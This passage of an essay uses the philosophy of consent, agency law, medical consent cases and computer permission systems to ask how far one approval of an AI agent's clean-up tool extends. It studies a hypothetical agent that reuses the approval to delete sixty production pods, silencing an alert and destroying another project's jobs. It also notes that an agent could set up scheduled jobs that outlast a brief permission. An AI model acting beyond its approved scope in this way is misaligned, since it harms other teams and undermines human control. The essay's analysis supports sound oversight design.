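Ichikawa argues that Dougherty has turned a duty to check into a condition of consent. In his example, a neighbour asks to use his garden to meet some friends. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words, and he rushes off. Ichikawa thinks he has consented, and that the neighbour, who can't be sure of this, has a separate duty to check. Under Dougherty's principle, he hasn't consented to the gathering until the neighbour has enough evidence. The neighbour could then create the permission by investigating, even though Ichikawa had done nothing more.

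The difference would matter in an incident review. Suppose Ana did approve production runs, but in an ambiguous message, and the agent deleted the pods without asking what she meant. On Ichikawa's view, the run had approval but the agent failed to check, while on Dougherty's, the run had no approval. To prevent a repeat, a company that took Ichikawa's view would fix the agent's checks, while one that took Dougherty's might wrongly tighten Ana's permissions.

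Ichikawa also thinks the principle demands too much. Under the principle, if there is a reasonable possibility that someone has an unspoken objection, nobody has their consent until the evidence rules it out, even if the objection doesn't exist. An agent might then have to ask whether Ana minds the tool running at night or after an update to the agent's language model, which would be close to asking her before every use.

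Bromwich objects that the principle settles little on its own, because it relies on judgements about which evidence people must reasonably accept, how much checking is adequate and how high the stakes are, and offers no way to make them. Woodard similarly objects that it gives little guidance, since the two sides in a dispute will probably disagree about what is reasonable. She also asks why people should control whether they consent but not what their consent covers, and says her intuitions about Dougherty's more contrived cases are often unclear.

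The lack of guidance is a serious problem for software, which has to decide before it deletes anything. But the other two accounts are no easier to apply, because nobody recorded what Ana had in mind or what the agent took her to mean. The evidence account also suits authorisation better, because the owners of the pods can examine the evidence but not Ana's intentions, and they have little reason to accept a loss because of something she privately meant.

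### One act, many descriptions

The evidence may show that Ana agreed to "clear failed pods" without showing how much that phrase includes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as agreement to another person's action "under a certain description". O'Neill's *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) explains why the description matters, and she and Neil Manson returned to the point in a 2007 book on informed consent.

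Her argument is that consent resembles belief. Someone can believe that the next speaker is dull without believing that the mayor is dull, even if the next speaker is the mayor, because they may not know this. In the same way, agreeing to an action under one description doesn't mean agreeing to it under another, even when both are accurate. O'Neill lists three things to which consent doesn't automatically transfer, and all of them come up in the case of the sixty pods:

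- **Logical implications.** Once another project uses the label `tier=backend`, deleting every failing pod with that label includes deleting that project's failing pods.
- **Causal consequences.** Deleting one of the pods destroys the only record of where a database conversion stopped.
- **More specific aspects.** The run deletes one particular pod, which Ana has never heard of.

In production, an accurate description of the run might be "destroy the evidence of a fault that affects customers", and Ana didn't agree to that either. *Not What I Agreed To* argues that in cases of deception, the person agreed to one act and a different act took place, rather than that their agreement doesn't count. Likewise, Monday's approval can be valid and still not cover the production run.

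But if approval never went beyond its description, Ana would not have fully approved even the run she was looking at, because every run has effects that nobody listed. On Monday, for example, the replacement pods briefly used extra processor time. O'Neill accepts that people consent to rather little in the required sense, and concludes that consent can justify rather little. *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) calls completely specific consent an illusion. It recommends procedures that let people control how much information they receive and withdraw consent they have already given.

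A usable rule therefore has to separate the omissions that matter from those that don't. One test is whether the missing fact would have led Ana to refuse. She would have cared about the database but not the processor time. Dougherty once defended a similar test for sexual consent, under which anything the person's will opposed defeated the consent, but has since abandoned it. Ichikawa explains that critics thought it gave too much weight to private prejudices. For Ana's approval, it makes more sense to ask whether the missing fact would have led a reasonable person in her job to refuse. That question leaves out her quirks, and others can try to answer it without her.

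### When the purpose changes

Suppose the production run deletes four pods, all with controllers that replace them. The effect on the cluster is the same as on Monday, but losing the logs is much more serious. Nobody needed them on Monday because the aim was to get a test running. In production, the engineers need to understand the crashes.

Many changes of purpose don't matter. If Ana lends Ben her car to go shopping and he visits his aunt on the way home, she is unlikely to object. Bromwich's example of a use that a loan clearly doesn't cover is a demolition derby, where the damage to the car would be enough reason to object. A new purpose is a problem when it makes the same effect more harmful, or when the approver's reason for saying yes no longer applies. Both are true of the production run. Ana agreed because restarting the pods would unblock a test, which doesn't justify silencing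 an alert about a fault nobody has investigated.

Ana's reason for approving can also stop applying even when the harm stays low. Suppose a colleague clears crashed pods from the test cluster just before a quality review so that the reviewers won't see how often the pods crash. The pods come back, and nobody loses anything they were using. Ana could still fairly say that she had not approved this, because she agreed to remove an obstacle to testing and her colleague is hiding a test result.

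### Authority in agency law

Agency law is about authorisation, so it is closer to Ana's position than the philosophy of consent is. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), taken from an influential summary of American agency law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Ana is her employer's agent in this sense. An AI program isn't a person, so the rules don't apply to it directly. But they address the same difficulty of applying someone else's general instruction in circumstances nobody discussed.

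Section 2.02 covers the scope of an agent's authority. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, reproduces the section with worked examples. An agent may do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. The test is how the agent reasonably understands the principal "when the agent determines how to act." The agent therefore has to interpret an instruction again in light of what it knows when it acts, even if the instruction seemed to allow the action when the principal gave it.

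A driver who agrees to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, because the trip requires it, but may not sell a house. If a collector called Paul hires Adam to buy first-edition gaming books, Adam may sign an ordinary purchase contract. But if the seller, who bullied Paul at school, adds a clause that sends any claims about the bullying to private arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign for Paul, even though buying the books still requires signing the seller's contract. The production run is similar because the agent makes a familiar call whose consequences have little to do with the original task.

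Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. An agent that lists the sixty pods and finds fifteen jobs that nothing will recreate should conclude that Ana would object. Its authority for that run would then end, even though Ana has not withdrawn her approval. The production run was probably never authorized under section 2.02, because silencing an alert was not incidental to unblocking a test.

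Both rules depend on the agent's judgement, and whether a language model can judge this reliably is a separate question. They may also favour an agent that doesn't check the circumstances before acting. Section 2.02 refers to circumstances "of which the agent has notice", so an agent that deletes pods without listing them first could claim it had no notice of the fifteen jobs. Software that follows these rules would also have to require the agent to check.

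Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 18-C, §5-910. TERMINATION OF POWER OF ATTORNEY OR AGENT'S AUTHORITY*, authority under a power of attorney continues despite the passage of time, unless the document says otherwise. But authority to perform one particular act ends once the act is done. For example, someone hired to sell a piece of land loses that authority once the land is sold, according to an old textbook on Chest of Books (*Sec. 91. By Terms Of Original Agreement* and the section after it).

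Ana's yes gave permission both to run the tool that day and to keep it. The permission to run it ended when the four pods were gone, so any authority for later runs must come from the permission to keep it.

### The argument for reuse

Someone who defends the production run could argue as follows:

1. The tool that ran in production is the tool that Ana approved.
2. Ana knew that the agent would keep the tool for later use.
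3. Anyone who approves a tool, knowing that an agent will keep it for later use, approves its later uses.
4. Therefore, Ana approved the production run.

The first premise is true here, though it would be false for the edited tool. But it concerns only the code, and the human has to approve an act, which also involves a selector, a cluster and a time. The same code can restart four test pods in one run and erase the evidence of a fault in another.

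Ana also knew that the agent would keep the tool, because the prompt proposed it. Not every user knows this, since the earlier KubeIntellect prompt mentioned only that the request would create new functionality. Even for Ana, the second premise doesn't establish that she agreed to later runs without a prompt. She could have agreed to keep the tool and still expected a prompt before each run, because keeping it would save the agent from writing the code again and her from reviewing it again.

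The third premise, which is easy to leave unstated, is false, and the argument fails without it. A company that adds a van to its fleet expects employees to drive it but hasn't approved every trip they might take. If the premise were true, Ana's yes would also cover a run that deleted every failing pod the company had. *Permissive consent* contrasts consent with abandonment. A traveller who deliberately abandons a bag at an airport gives up her claim to it altogether, so whoever takes it does her no wrong. Consent permits only particular actions by particular people. Under the third premise, Ana's approval would amount to abandoning all control over the tool.

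The best defence of reuse is the more modest claim that an approver who knowingly accepts a general tool has accepted some variation in how it runs. Ana read a function that takes a selector, so she could see that it would delete different pods on different days. If she had wanted only those four pods gone, the agent could have deleted them by name without saving a tool. Approval can't be wholly specific anyway, as the 2003 paper says of consent, so a later run can't be excluded merely because it differs from Monday's.

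The law also lets people approve types of act. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can consent in advance to a specified type of act that would otherwise breach the agent's duties, such as the duty of loyalty, if such acts could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. The agent must also have disclosed the facts that would affect the principal's judgement, unless the principal already knows them or doesn't want to know them. If this standard applied here, Ana's approval would cover Tuesday's run, in which all four new pods have controllers.

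Ana's approval would not cover the production run. The function has an input for choosing pods but none for the cluster or the purpose, so its generality is no evidence that she accepted changes in either. O'Neill warns against inferring consent from silence, because people would then have consented to everything they failed to reject. Ana's failure to object therefore doesn't establish consent, even if she could see, as an engineer, that nothing in the code restricted the tool to the test cluster. She may have said nothing about production because nobody mentioned it.

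The sixty pods are harder to exclude from Ana's approval. A selector is meant to match whatever carries the label, so she accepted that the number would change, and six pods would hardly have surprised her. She had much less reason on Monday to expect sixty, some of them another project's one-off jobs. Neither Dougherty's principle nor the Restatement specifies how many pods her approval covers. The agent wrote both the tool and the request for approval, so it could have asked her how many pods she was willing to lose instead of leaving her to set a limit herself.

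## How does medicine treat consent to repeated treatment?

Doctors often repeat a treatment many times after a patient has agreed to it once. Lawmakers and regulators have had to decide how many treatments one consent covers, how long it lasts, and what ends it. Earlier, courts had to settle how far consent to a single operation extends.

### The other ear

In 1905, the Minnesota Supreme Court considered whether a patient's consent to surgery on one ear covered surgery on the other. According to the opinion in *Mohr v. Williams*, reproduced by Justia, a woman agreed to let a St. Paul ear surgeon remove a polyp and diseased bones from her right ear. Once she was unconscious, he fully examined her left ear for the first time. It was in a worse state than the right, which was less diseased than he had expected, so he operated on the left ear instead. The evidence showed that the operation was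 skilful and generally beneficial, but the woman said it had damaged her hearing. She sued for assault and battery, and a jury awarded her $14,322.50.

The trial judge thought the sum excessive and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court upheld that order but refused to end the case in the surgeon's favour. It reasoned that a patient who weighs the risks of a particular operation and agrees to it has in effect made a contract that authorises the surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further." Operating beyond that consent is battery, even if the surgeon is careful and means well, although a jury should consider the benefit and his good faith when setting damages.

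The surgeon also argued that the patient's family doctor had been in the room and had not objected. The court replied that the patient had invited her doctor to calm her nerves, and that nothing showed he had authority to agree to a different operation. Similarly, if a colleague of Ana's watches an agent work and says nothing, that doesn't show the colleague had authority to approve the work.

The court allowed two exceptions. A surgeon may treat an unconscious person in an emergency, and may extend an operation to deal with an unexpected condition that endangers the patient's life or health. The operation on the left ear did not clearly fit either exception. The surgeon found the disease in a separate examination, after deciding that the planned operation was unnecessary. The court let a jury decide how urgent the problem was.

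The production run is similar because the agent took the same kind of action Ana had agreed to, but in a different place and for a different reason.

### The cysts

Half a century later, the North Carolina Supreme Court interpreted a patient's consent more broadly. In *Phoebe G. Kennedy v. Dr. Fountain Parrott* (1956), a woman had agreed to have her appendix removed. During the operation, the surgeon found enlarged cysts on her left ovary and punctured them. She later developed phlebitis (an inflamed vein) in her leg, and argued that he had punctured the cysts without her consent.

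She lost. The court held that consent to a major internal operation is general unless there is proof to the contrary. The surgeon may then go further than planned if four conditions hold:

- The diseased condition is in the area of the original incision.
- Sound professional judgement calls for treating it.
- The patient can't consent at the time.
- Nobody with authority to consent for the patient is immediately available.

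The court reasoned that surgery had changed. The older, stricter rule dates from a time when surgeons operated on conscious patients at home and could ask for their consent. A patient under anaesthesia can't answer, and a surgeon can't finish diagnosing an internal illness until after the first cut. The old rule would have required Parrott to leave an unconscious patient on the table while he looked for a relative, or to close the incision and tell her later about cysts that might become dangerous.

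Both courts would probably have required separate consent for the ear, which was nowhere near the planned incision. They differ on what a surgeon may treat in the area of the incision without further consent. The Minnesota court required a danger to life or health, while the North Carolina court allowed treatment of any abnormal or diseased condition.

The North Carolina court's reasoning depends on the patient being unable to answer. It therefore only weakly supports letting the agent delete all sixty pods, even though the extra pods match the approved selector and are on the approved cluster. Ana is at work, her agent can message her, and a crashed pod can usually wait ten minutes. The reasoning would apply more strongly if she were asleep and the failing pods were about to bring down the cluster.

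Doctors can avoid much of this difficulty by asking beforehand. *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, took effect in November 2020. It states: "You must not exceed the scope of a patient's consent, except in an emergency." It stresses agreeing the scope in advance when treatment comes in stages, when different professionals provide different parts of it, or when a doctor may have the chance to do something further while the patient cannot decide.

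### Consent to a course of treatment

Some laws expressly let one consent cover many treatments. One is the *Mental Health Act 1983*, under which hospitals in England and Wales can detain and treat some people with a mental disorder. Section 59 provides that a patient's consent "may relate to a plan of treatment", with one or more forms of treatment given "whether within a specified period or otherwise", so the plan doesn't need an end date.

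Section 60, in *Part IV Consent to Treatment*, balances this by letting a patient who has agreed to a plan withdraw consent "at any time". The patient can refuse all remaining treatment or only certain kinds, such as one drug but not another. If a patient loses the ability to understand the treatment partway through, the law treats the consent as withdrawn. Both rules have an exception for urgent treatment.

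Withdrawing consent doesn't always stop the treatment. When a patient withdraws partway through, the Act's safeguards apply "as if the remainder of the treatment were a separate form of treatment." For medicine, those safeguards are in section 58, also in *Part IV Consent to Treatment*. They begin three months after the hospital first gives a detained patient medicine for the disorder. From then on, treatment can continue in two ways. Either the patient consents and a doctor or other approved clinician certifies that the patient understands the medicine's "nature, purpose and likely effects", or an independent doctor certifies that the medicine is appropriate even though the patient can't understand it or has refused.

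Parliament has since voted to tighten these rules. The *Mental Health Act 2025* shortens the three-month period to two months. It also requires a "compelling reason", as well as a second opinion, before a hospital gives medicine to a patient who is able to decide and hasn't consented. In July 2026, the 1983 Act did not yet include the new section. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, expects the first major phase of reform in 2027.

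California sets firmer limits for electroconvulsive treatment, in which doctors pass a current across the brain to cause a seizure. *Welfare and Institutions Code section 5326.7*, as published by Public.Law, requires a patient's written consent to set a "specified maximum number of treatments" and a maximum period for giving them, "not to exceed 30 days". The patient can withdraw consent orally or in writing "at any time before or between treatments", with immediate effect. Any further treatments require "a renewed written informed consent."

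The California Department of Health Care Services' *Electroconvulsive Treatment (ECT), Informed Consent Form* has blanks for the number of treatments per week, the number of weeks and the total number of treatments. Section 5326.7 covers involuntary patients, and a neighbouring section, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code*, applies the same limits on consent to voluntary patients.

If a patient agrees to eight sessions within three weeks, a ninth session needs a new form even if the first eight went well, and so does any session in the fourth week. Anyone can check these limits by counting, without judging whether circumstances have changed. But the limits don't account for changes in the patient's health. If the patient developed a serious heart problem after the second session, the remaining six would still be within both limits. This is one reason California doesn't rely on the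 patient's consent alone. For involuntary patients, two other physicians must also review the records and both agree that the treatment is justified.

### When to ask again

Limiting each consent to a fixed number of transfusions would make little sense for somebody who needs blood every few weeks for life. In June 2025, the UK's advisory committee on the safety of blood, tissues and organs (SaBTO) approved new advice, *Patient consent and shared decision-making for blood transfusion*. The advice recommends "full and informed consent" at the start of long-term treatment, including an explanation of the long-term effects. SaBTO considers it neither necessary nor practical to repeat the whole process before every transfusion.

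SaBTO says that consent to repeated transfusions should be formally renewed if the patient raises a concern or asks to review it, or if new information appears about the risks or about other treatments. Doctors must also agree with the patient how long the consent will last. SaBTO contrasts someone with an inherited blood disorder, who has regular transfusions for a single condition, with a cancer patient who has surgery, then chemotherapy, then more surgery, and who may need transfusions for a different reason at each stage.

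At Cabrini, an Australian hospital group, staff must record on a form how long a consent to blood products will last. Its *Consent Form Guide 2024* suggests a single episode or the current admission for surgery, and up to 12 months for cancer treatment.

Even when consent is long-lasting, the staff member giving the blood transfusion must check each time that valid consent is on record. Under SaBTO's advice, this check replaces a full discussion, so it matters whether the original discussion took place. A 2024 national audit found that only 36% of cases had a record of the patient receiving both spoken and written information, up from 26% in 2021. Some staff may have talked to patients without recording it, but the next person to give a transfusion would have no way of knowing.

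The GMC says doctors should review every decision immediately before treatment, and it describes six situations in which this is particularly important. Several of them closely resemble situations in Ana's case.

| The GMC's reason for a review | Counterpart for the clean-up tool |
|---|---|
| A colleague, not the treating doctor, first saw the patient | Ben's run |
| Significant time has passed | Any run weeks after Monday |
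| The patient's condition has changed | The sixty pods |
| The patient may have had a change of mind | Ana has complained about the tool |
| Any aspect of the treatment has changed | The edited tool |
| New information about benefits or harms has appeared | Somebody has found a bug in the tool |

In the six listed situations, a doctor shouldn't assume that consent still holds, but it hasn't necessarily lapsed. A review can be short, and the patient often confirms the original decision.

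The production run has no obvious place in the table. A doctor wouldn't treat one patient based on another's consent, and the purpose of treatment rarely changes, because it is nearly always the patient's health. Drug orders and medical research are better comparisons for changes of purpose.

### As-needed orders

Hospital doctors often prescribe a drug "as needed" (PRN, *pro re nata*). Such an order permits a dose only when a named condition is present. A typical order might allow one gram of paracetamol for pain, with at least four hours between doses and no more than four grams in 24 hours. When the patient reports pain, the nurse checks the time and amount of earlier doses and, if the order allows another, gives it without calling the doctor.

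Suppose the patient has a fever but no pain. The drug, the dose and the patient are the same, but the order doesn't cover giving the drug for a fever. The doctor may need to know about the fever before anyone brings it down, because it could be a sign of infection. Clearing the pods in the production run causes a similar problem, because it removes the evidence engineers need to find the fault.

An order of this kind is only as clear as the condition it sets. A nurse can apply "for pain" fairly easily by asking the patient, but "for agitation" leaves much more to the nurse's judgment, and two nurses might reasonably disagree about the same patient.

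As-needed orders also involve two permissions, the doctor's order and the patient's consent. The order authorises the nurse to give the drug, but the patient can still refuse any dose. Ana's approval is more like the doctor's order, because it is an authorisation. Nothing in her case corresponds to the patient's right to refuse each dose, unless the owners of the pods can object.

Patient-controlled pain relief removes the nurse from each decision. The patient presses a button, and a pump gives a small preset dose of a drug such as morphine, then ignores the button for several minutes. The pump enforces these limits, but safety also depends on the patient, who will stop pressing when too drowsy. Hospitals therefore tell relatives not to press the button for a sleeping patient. The pump's limits would still apply, but the person receiving the drug would no longer be deciding when to take more.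 An agent that calls Ana's tool while she is away has the same problem, even if the software enforces every limit she set.

### The Havasupai samples

Researchers can keep blood samples after the study people gave them for and use them for something else. The Havasupai, a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon, began giving blood to researchers at Arizona State University in 1990. They had a very high rate of diabetes and hoped the research would help. The university's researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Some of the conclusions about origins contradicted the tribe's traditional stories, according to Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010).

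The consent form covered much more than the donors thought they were agreeing to. About 100 members of the Havasupai tribe signed it, allowing research to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", according to *Health Law* (2011). The geneticist in charge, Therese Markow, said she had permission for wider studies. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* accepts that the form's wording would permit additional studies, though the donors believed they were helping only with diabetes.

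The form may not settle the matter, because the researchers knew more than it contained. Markow had wanted to include schizophrenia from the start, but John Martin, the colleague who had brought her into the project, reportedly told her he didn't think the tribe would be interested. On an evidence account of consent, that remark would count against the broad reading. The form also fits the study of tribal origins poorly, since a people's ancestry isn't a disorder.

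The tribe's members learned of the other studies in 2003 and sued. No court decided what they had agreed to. A trial court ruled against them because they had not followed Arizona's rules for giving notice of a claim, but the Arizona Court of Appeals reversed that ruling in November 2008 and sent the cases back (*Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation*). In April 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members. It also agreed to return more than 100 DNA samples (Couzin-Frankel, 2010, *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*). Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, point out that the settlement left the wider question for genetic research open.

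Anyone who writes a broad approval prompt risks a similar dispute. If Ana had skimmed and approved a prompt that covered every cluster, her company could have pointed to the record, much as Markow could point to the form, but it would still have faced an angry engineer and a dispute about what she meant to approve.

### Study-specific, broad and dynamic consent

Researchers who want to reuse donated samples have three main options. With study-specific consent, they ask donors again for each new study, which is slow and sometimes impossible because people move or die. With broad consent, donors agree once to a range of future research, usually on the understanding that a committee will review each study. With dynamic consent, donors use a website or app to see how researchers are using their samples, receive new requests and change their choices.

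Broad consent is therefore only partly like approving a tool once. The donor isn't asked again, but somebody else normally reviews each new use. If Ana's company copied this arrangement, she would approve a type of clean-up, and a reviewer would decide whether each new use belonged to that type.

Since a major revision took general effect in 2019, the US federal rules on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, have included a form of broad consent for storing and reusing identifiable samples and data. The consent must describe the types of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect it to permit the studies that follow. It must also say how long researchers may keep and use the material, which can be indefinitely. Unless researchers will tell donors about each study, they must warn donors that the material may be used in studies they never hear about, including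 some they would have refused.

That warning is unusually frank, and no approval prompt described so far contains anything like it. Under the same rules, if someone declines broad consent, an ethics committee can't later waive the need for consent to reuse that person's identifiable material. But researchers can often avoid the consent requirement by removing identifying details, because the rules generally don't treat research on material that nobody can readily trace to a donor as research on human subjects. Removing the donors' names would not have met the tribe's objection to studies of its origins.

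Donors who agree to "future research" may not picture the studies they would refuse. Dynamic consent lets them object when such a study comes up, but as with any system of repeated requests, some people will stop reading them. The designers then have to decide how to treat a donor who doesn't reply. If they count silence as a yes, dynamic consent becomes broad consent for everyone who has stopped reading. If they count it as a no, researchers lose samples that many donors would have let them use.

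### The limits that recur

These arrangements draw on the same few limits, in different combinations.

| Arrangement | Number | Time | Condition or purpose | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroconvulsive treatment, California | Stated maximum | At most 30 days | The treatment described on the form | Any time before or between treatments |
| Plan of treatment, England and Wales | None required | Optional | The forms of treatment in the plan | Any time, but an independent doctor can authorise some treatment anyway |
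| Long-term transfusion, UK | None | Agreed with the patient | The illness that requires transfusions | Any time |
| As-needed drug order | Maximum per day | Until the order ends | A named symptom | The patient can refuse any dose |
| Broad consent to research, US | None | Stated, possibly indefinite | The types of research described | Any time, though completed research stands |

Every arrangement limits treatment to a particular condition or purpose and allows some form of refusal or withdrawal. Strict limits on the number of treatments and the period they cover apply where the treatment is drastic and the patient may be in hospital involuntarily. Long-term transfusion has neither limit, probably because the need is lasting and an interruption could do harm. By the same reasoning, a tool that permanently deletes things would need a strict limit on the number of uses, while approval for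 a tool that only reads logs could last a long time.

### Where the comparison fails

Patients consent to what happens to their own bodies, so SaBTO accepts that an adult who is able to decide may make choices that doctors think unwise. Ana has no such freedom, because the cluster isn't hers. The right to withdraw also protects patients well because the person harmed can stop the treatment. If the tool deletes the `data` team's pods, Ana may feel no effect, and the team was never asked for consent, so it has none to withdraw.

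The Havasupai dispute is closer to her situation in this respect. A study of the tribe's origins concerned every member, including those who had never given blood, and no individual donor could agree to it for the others.

The other difference is that a clinician sees the patient each time. A nurse who gives the tenth transfusion can notice a rash, hear that the patient felt ill after the ninth, or ask. Software can check conditions somebody has written down, such as whether each pod has a controller, but a good nurse also notices problems nobody thought to list. SaBTO can recommend a single full consent at the start partly because trained staff will keep checking on the patient. If a company let Ana's approval last for a year on the model of long-term transfusion but let the tool run unattended, it would copy the lasting permission without the checks that make it reasonable.

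Medical treatments are also repeated much more slowly than an agent can rerun a tool. Patients who have a transfusion every few weeks have time between treatments to notice a problem and raise it, whereas an agent could run the clean-up tool on twenty clusters before Ana had read the first result. In thirty days, a patient could have about a dozen sessions of electroconvulsive treatment at the usual pace, but an agent could run a tool thousands of times. A time limit would therefore protect Ana's colleagues much less than it protects a patient.

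## How do computer systems treat a remembered permission?

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for designing systems that protect information. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They added that if someone's authority changes, the system must update any results it has remembered.

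The principle requires the software to check for permission before every use, but it doesn't require the software to ask a person each time, so a standing permission can satisfy it. Suppose Ana withdraws her approval of `clear_failed_pods` on Wednesday. If her agent's software looks up the approval at every call, it will refuse Thursday's run, but if it reuses the result of a single lookup from Monday, when the agent started, it will allow the run.

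Systems remember permissions partly because checking takes time and some programs read or write data thousands of times a second. Unix-like systems check a program's rights when it opens a file. The program can then keep reading the open file even if the owner later removes the program's right to read it.

Remembering a permission also avoids interruptions. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an owner who revokes access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting that person finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting them off immediately could badly disrupt their work. And if each check means asking a human, nobody could answer at every access.

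### Permissions that run out

On Linux and similar systems, the `sudo` command lets an authorised user run another command with administrator rights. It requires a password, then doesn't require it again for a set period. According to the manual page *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, this period is five minutes by default and applies separately to each terminal window. Datadog's *Require Re-Authentication When Using the sudo Command* gives the default on Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, as 15 minutes. Users can end the period early with `sudo -k`.

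`sudo` remembers only that the right person entered a password, so it still checks each command against the list of what that person may run. But every `sudo` command restarts the time limit, so the limit applies to idle time, not total time. A program that used `sudo` every four minutes could continue all day on one password. If Ana's agent ran its commands in her terminal, it could do this too, and `sudo` would treat the commands as hers.

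The developers of `sudo` have gradually tied the record to more facts. At first it was an empty file for each user, and the file's modification time served as the time stamp. Later versions added the terminal, the login session and the time the session began, mainly so that nobody could reuse the record in another session or after the user had logged out. Ubuntu's *USN-7867-1* describes a flaw in sudo-rs, a rewrite of `sudo`. The program mishandled these records under two settings that change whose password it asks for. In some configurations, an attacker with access to the machine might have been able to bypass the password check.

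The effects of a permission can also outlast its time limit. The documentation for Fedora, another version of Linux, warns that an attacker who takes over an account can use `sudo` to open a new administrator session. That session continues after the five minutes are up. An agent could likewise use a brief permission to set up a scheduled job that keeps running after the permission expires.

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service puts time limits on administrator rights. An employee can be eligible for a role without holding its powers. Microsoft explains that eligible administrators activate the role when they need it, and that the powers later expire. According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, an organisation can set the maximum activation time from 1 to 24 hours, and can also require a written reason, a support-ticket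 number or another person's approval.

If Ana's company gave out production rights this way, an agent acting with her rights couldn't delete production pods until she had activated the role. After that, it could do anything the role permitted until the time ran out. Ana might activate the role to repair one fault, and her agent might use it to silence an alert about another. The ticket number wouldn't prevent this, because the service doesn't check it against any ticketing system.

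Long activations make this more likely. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) reports that many organisations let highly privileged roles stay active for more than four hours, although administrators usually need them only for short tasks. Users can choose a shorter period but often leave the setting unchanged.

Android can end a permission after a single use of an app. The blog post *Understanding Android's One-Time Permissions and Their Privacy Implications* (2025) summarises the official rule. The app can use the microphone or camera while it is visible and briefly after the user switches away. If the user closes the app, it loses the permission at once.

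Android also removes permissions from apps that people have stopped using. Permissions used to last until the user revoked them or removed the app, and most users never reviewed them, according to XDA Developers' *Google will expand the permission auto-reset feature to Android 6.0+ devices*. Android 11 began removing them automatically after "a few months" without use, and Google (2021) announced that it would extend the feature to billions of older phones. The feature is on by default for apps built for Android 11 or later.

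The Register (2021) asked Google how long "a few months" was, and a spokesperson confirmed that the company had left it vague so that nobody could game the limit. A developer who knew the exact number could program an app to arrange some activity just before the deadline. But *Android 12*, a personal blog post, reports a setting of 90 days on one phone.

None of these time limits would distinguish Ana's harmless run on Tuesday from the run on sixty pods on Thursday. If Monday's approval lasted five minutes or eight hours, the software would ask again on both days. If it lapsed after 90 days without use, the software wouldn't ask on either day, because the tool runs every morning. Removing unused approvals is more helpful with forgotten tools, such as one that an agent finds in the library next spring and runs on the production cluster.

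### Usage control

*The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), by Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu, extends the permission check from the moment of access to the whole period of use. A system that follows the model can re-evaluate its decision while somebody is using a resource and end their access if the decision changes. Using the resource can also change the facts that the next decision depends on. For example, a customer with prepaid credit may play a song only if the credit covers the price, and playing it reduces the credit.

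Decisions in the model can depend on three kinds of requirement. Authorisations concern attributes of the user and the resource, such as the user's credit. Obligations are things the user has to do, such as accepting a licence. Conditions concern the surroundings, such as the time of day or how busy the system is.

The basic statement is `allowed(s, o, r)`, which means that subject `s` may exercise right `r` on object `o`. Suppose Ana lets her agent use the clean-up tool to delete at most 20 pods during one week. In simplified notation, with `n` for the number of pods a run would delete, the rule is:

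```
allowed(agent, tool, run)  ⇒  n ≤ budget
preUpdate(budget):  budget = budget − n
stopped(agent, tool, run)  ⇐  approval is withdrawn
```

The first line permits a run only if enough of the budget remains. The second reduces the budget just before the run begins. The third ends a run in progress if Ana withdraws her approval.

| Day | Pods to delete | Budget before | Result | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
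| Monday | 4 | 20 | Runs | 16 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 16 | Runs | 12 |
| Wednesday | 5 | 12 | Runs | 7 |
| Thursday | 60 | 7 | Refused | 7 |

Ana wrote this rule on Monday without knowing about the other project's pods, and it still stops Thursday's run. It would also block a harmless run on eight pods that day, but allow a run on six one-off jobs that nothing will recreate, because it checks only the number of pods, not what they hold.

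If two agents read a budget of 12 deletions at the same moment and each deletes 10 pods, together they exceed the limit. The software therefore has to check and reduce the budget in one indivisible step to avoid repeating the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Stopping a run partway is less useful for deletions than for many other actions. If a customer's subscription ends halfway through a film, the player can stop before the customer sees the rest. If Ana withdraws her approval after the tool has deleted ten of sixty pods, the rule can't restore those ten, and it saves the other fifty only if the tool deletes slowly enough for her to notice in time.

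### What people would have allowed

A rule of this kind uses only the facts chosen for it, so the designer needs to know which facts would change the approver's answer. Some of the best evidence comes from research on phone apps. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues lent 36 people modified Android phones for a week. The phones logged 27 million uses of permissions and took screenshots at random moments when an app sought sensitive data, such as the person's location or text messages. At the end of the week, the participants looked at their own screenshots, learned what data the app had sought, and said whether they would have blocked the request.

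Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. They objected to 29% of requests from apps that were visible on screen and 43% from apps running in the background. In about half of the objections, the person thought the app didn't need the data for its job. One participant couldn't see why an alarm clock needed its owner's location. In another third, the person considered the data private whether or not the app needed it.

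Phones don't prompt the user every time an app requests a sensitive permission because the requests are too frequent. In the same log, apps made 213 such requests an hour for each person, or about one every 17 seconds. Wijesekera and colleagues doubted that prompting only at the first use would work, because someone might agree while using an app and not expect it to collect the same data later in the background. They couldn't test this because their phones ran an older version of Android that requested every permission at installation.

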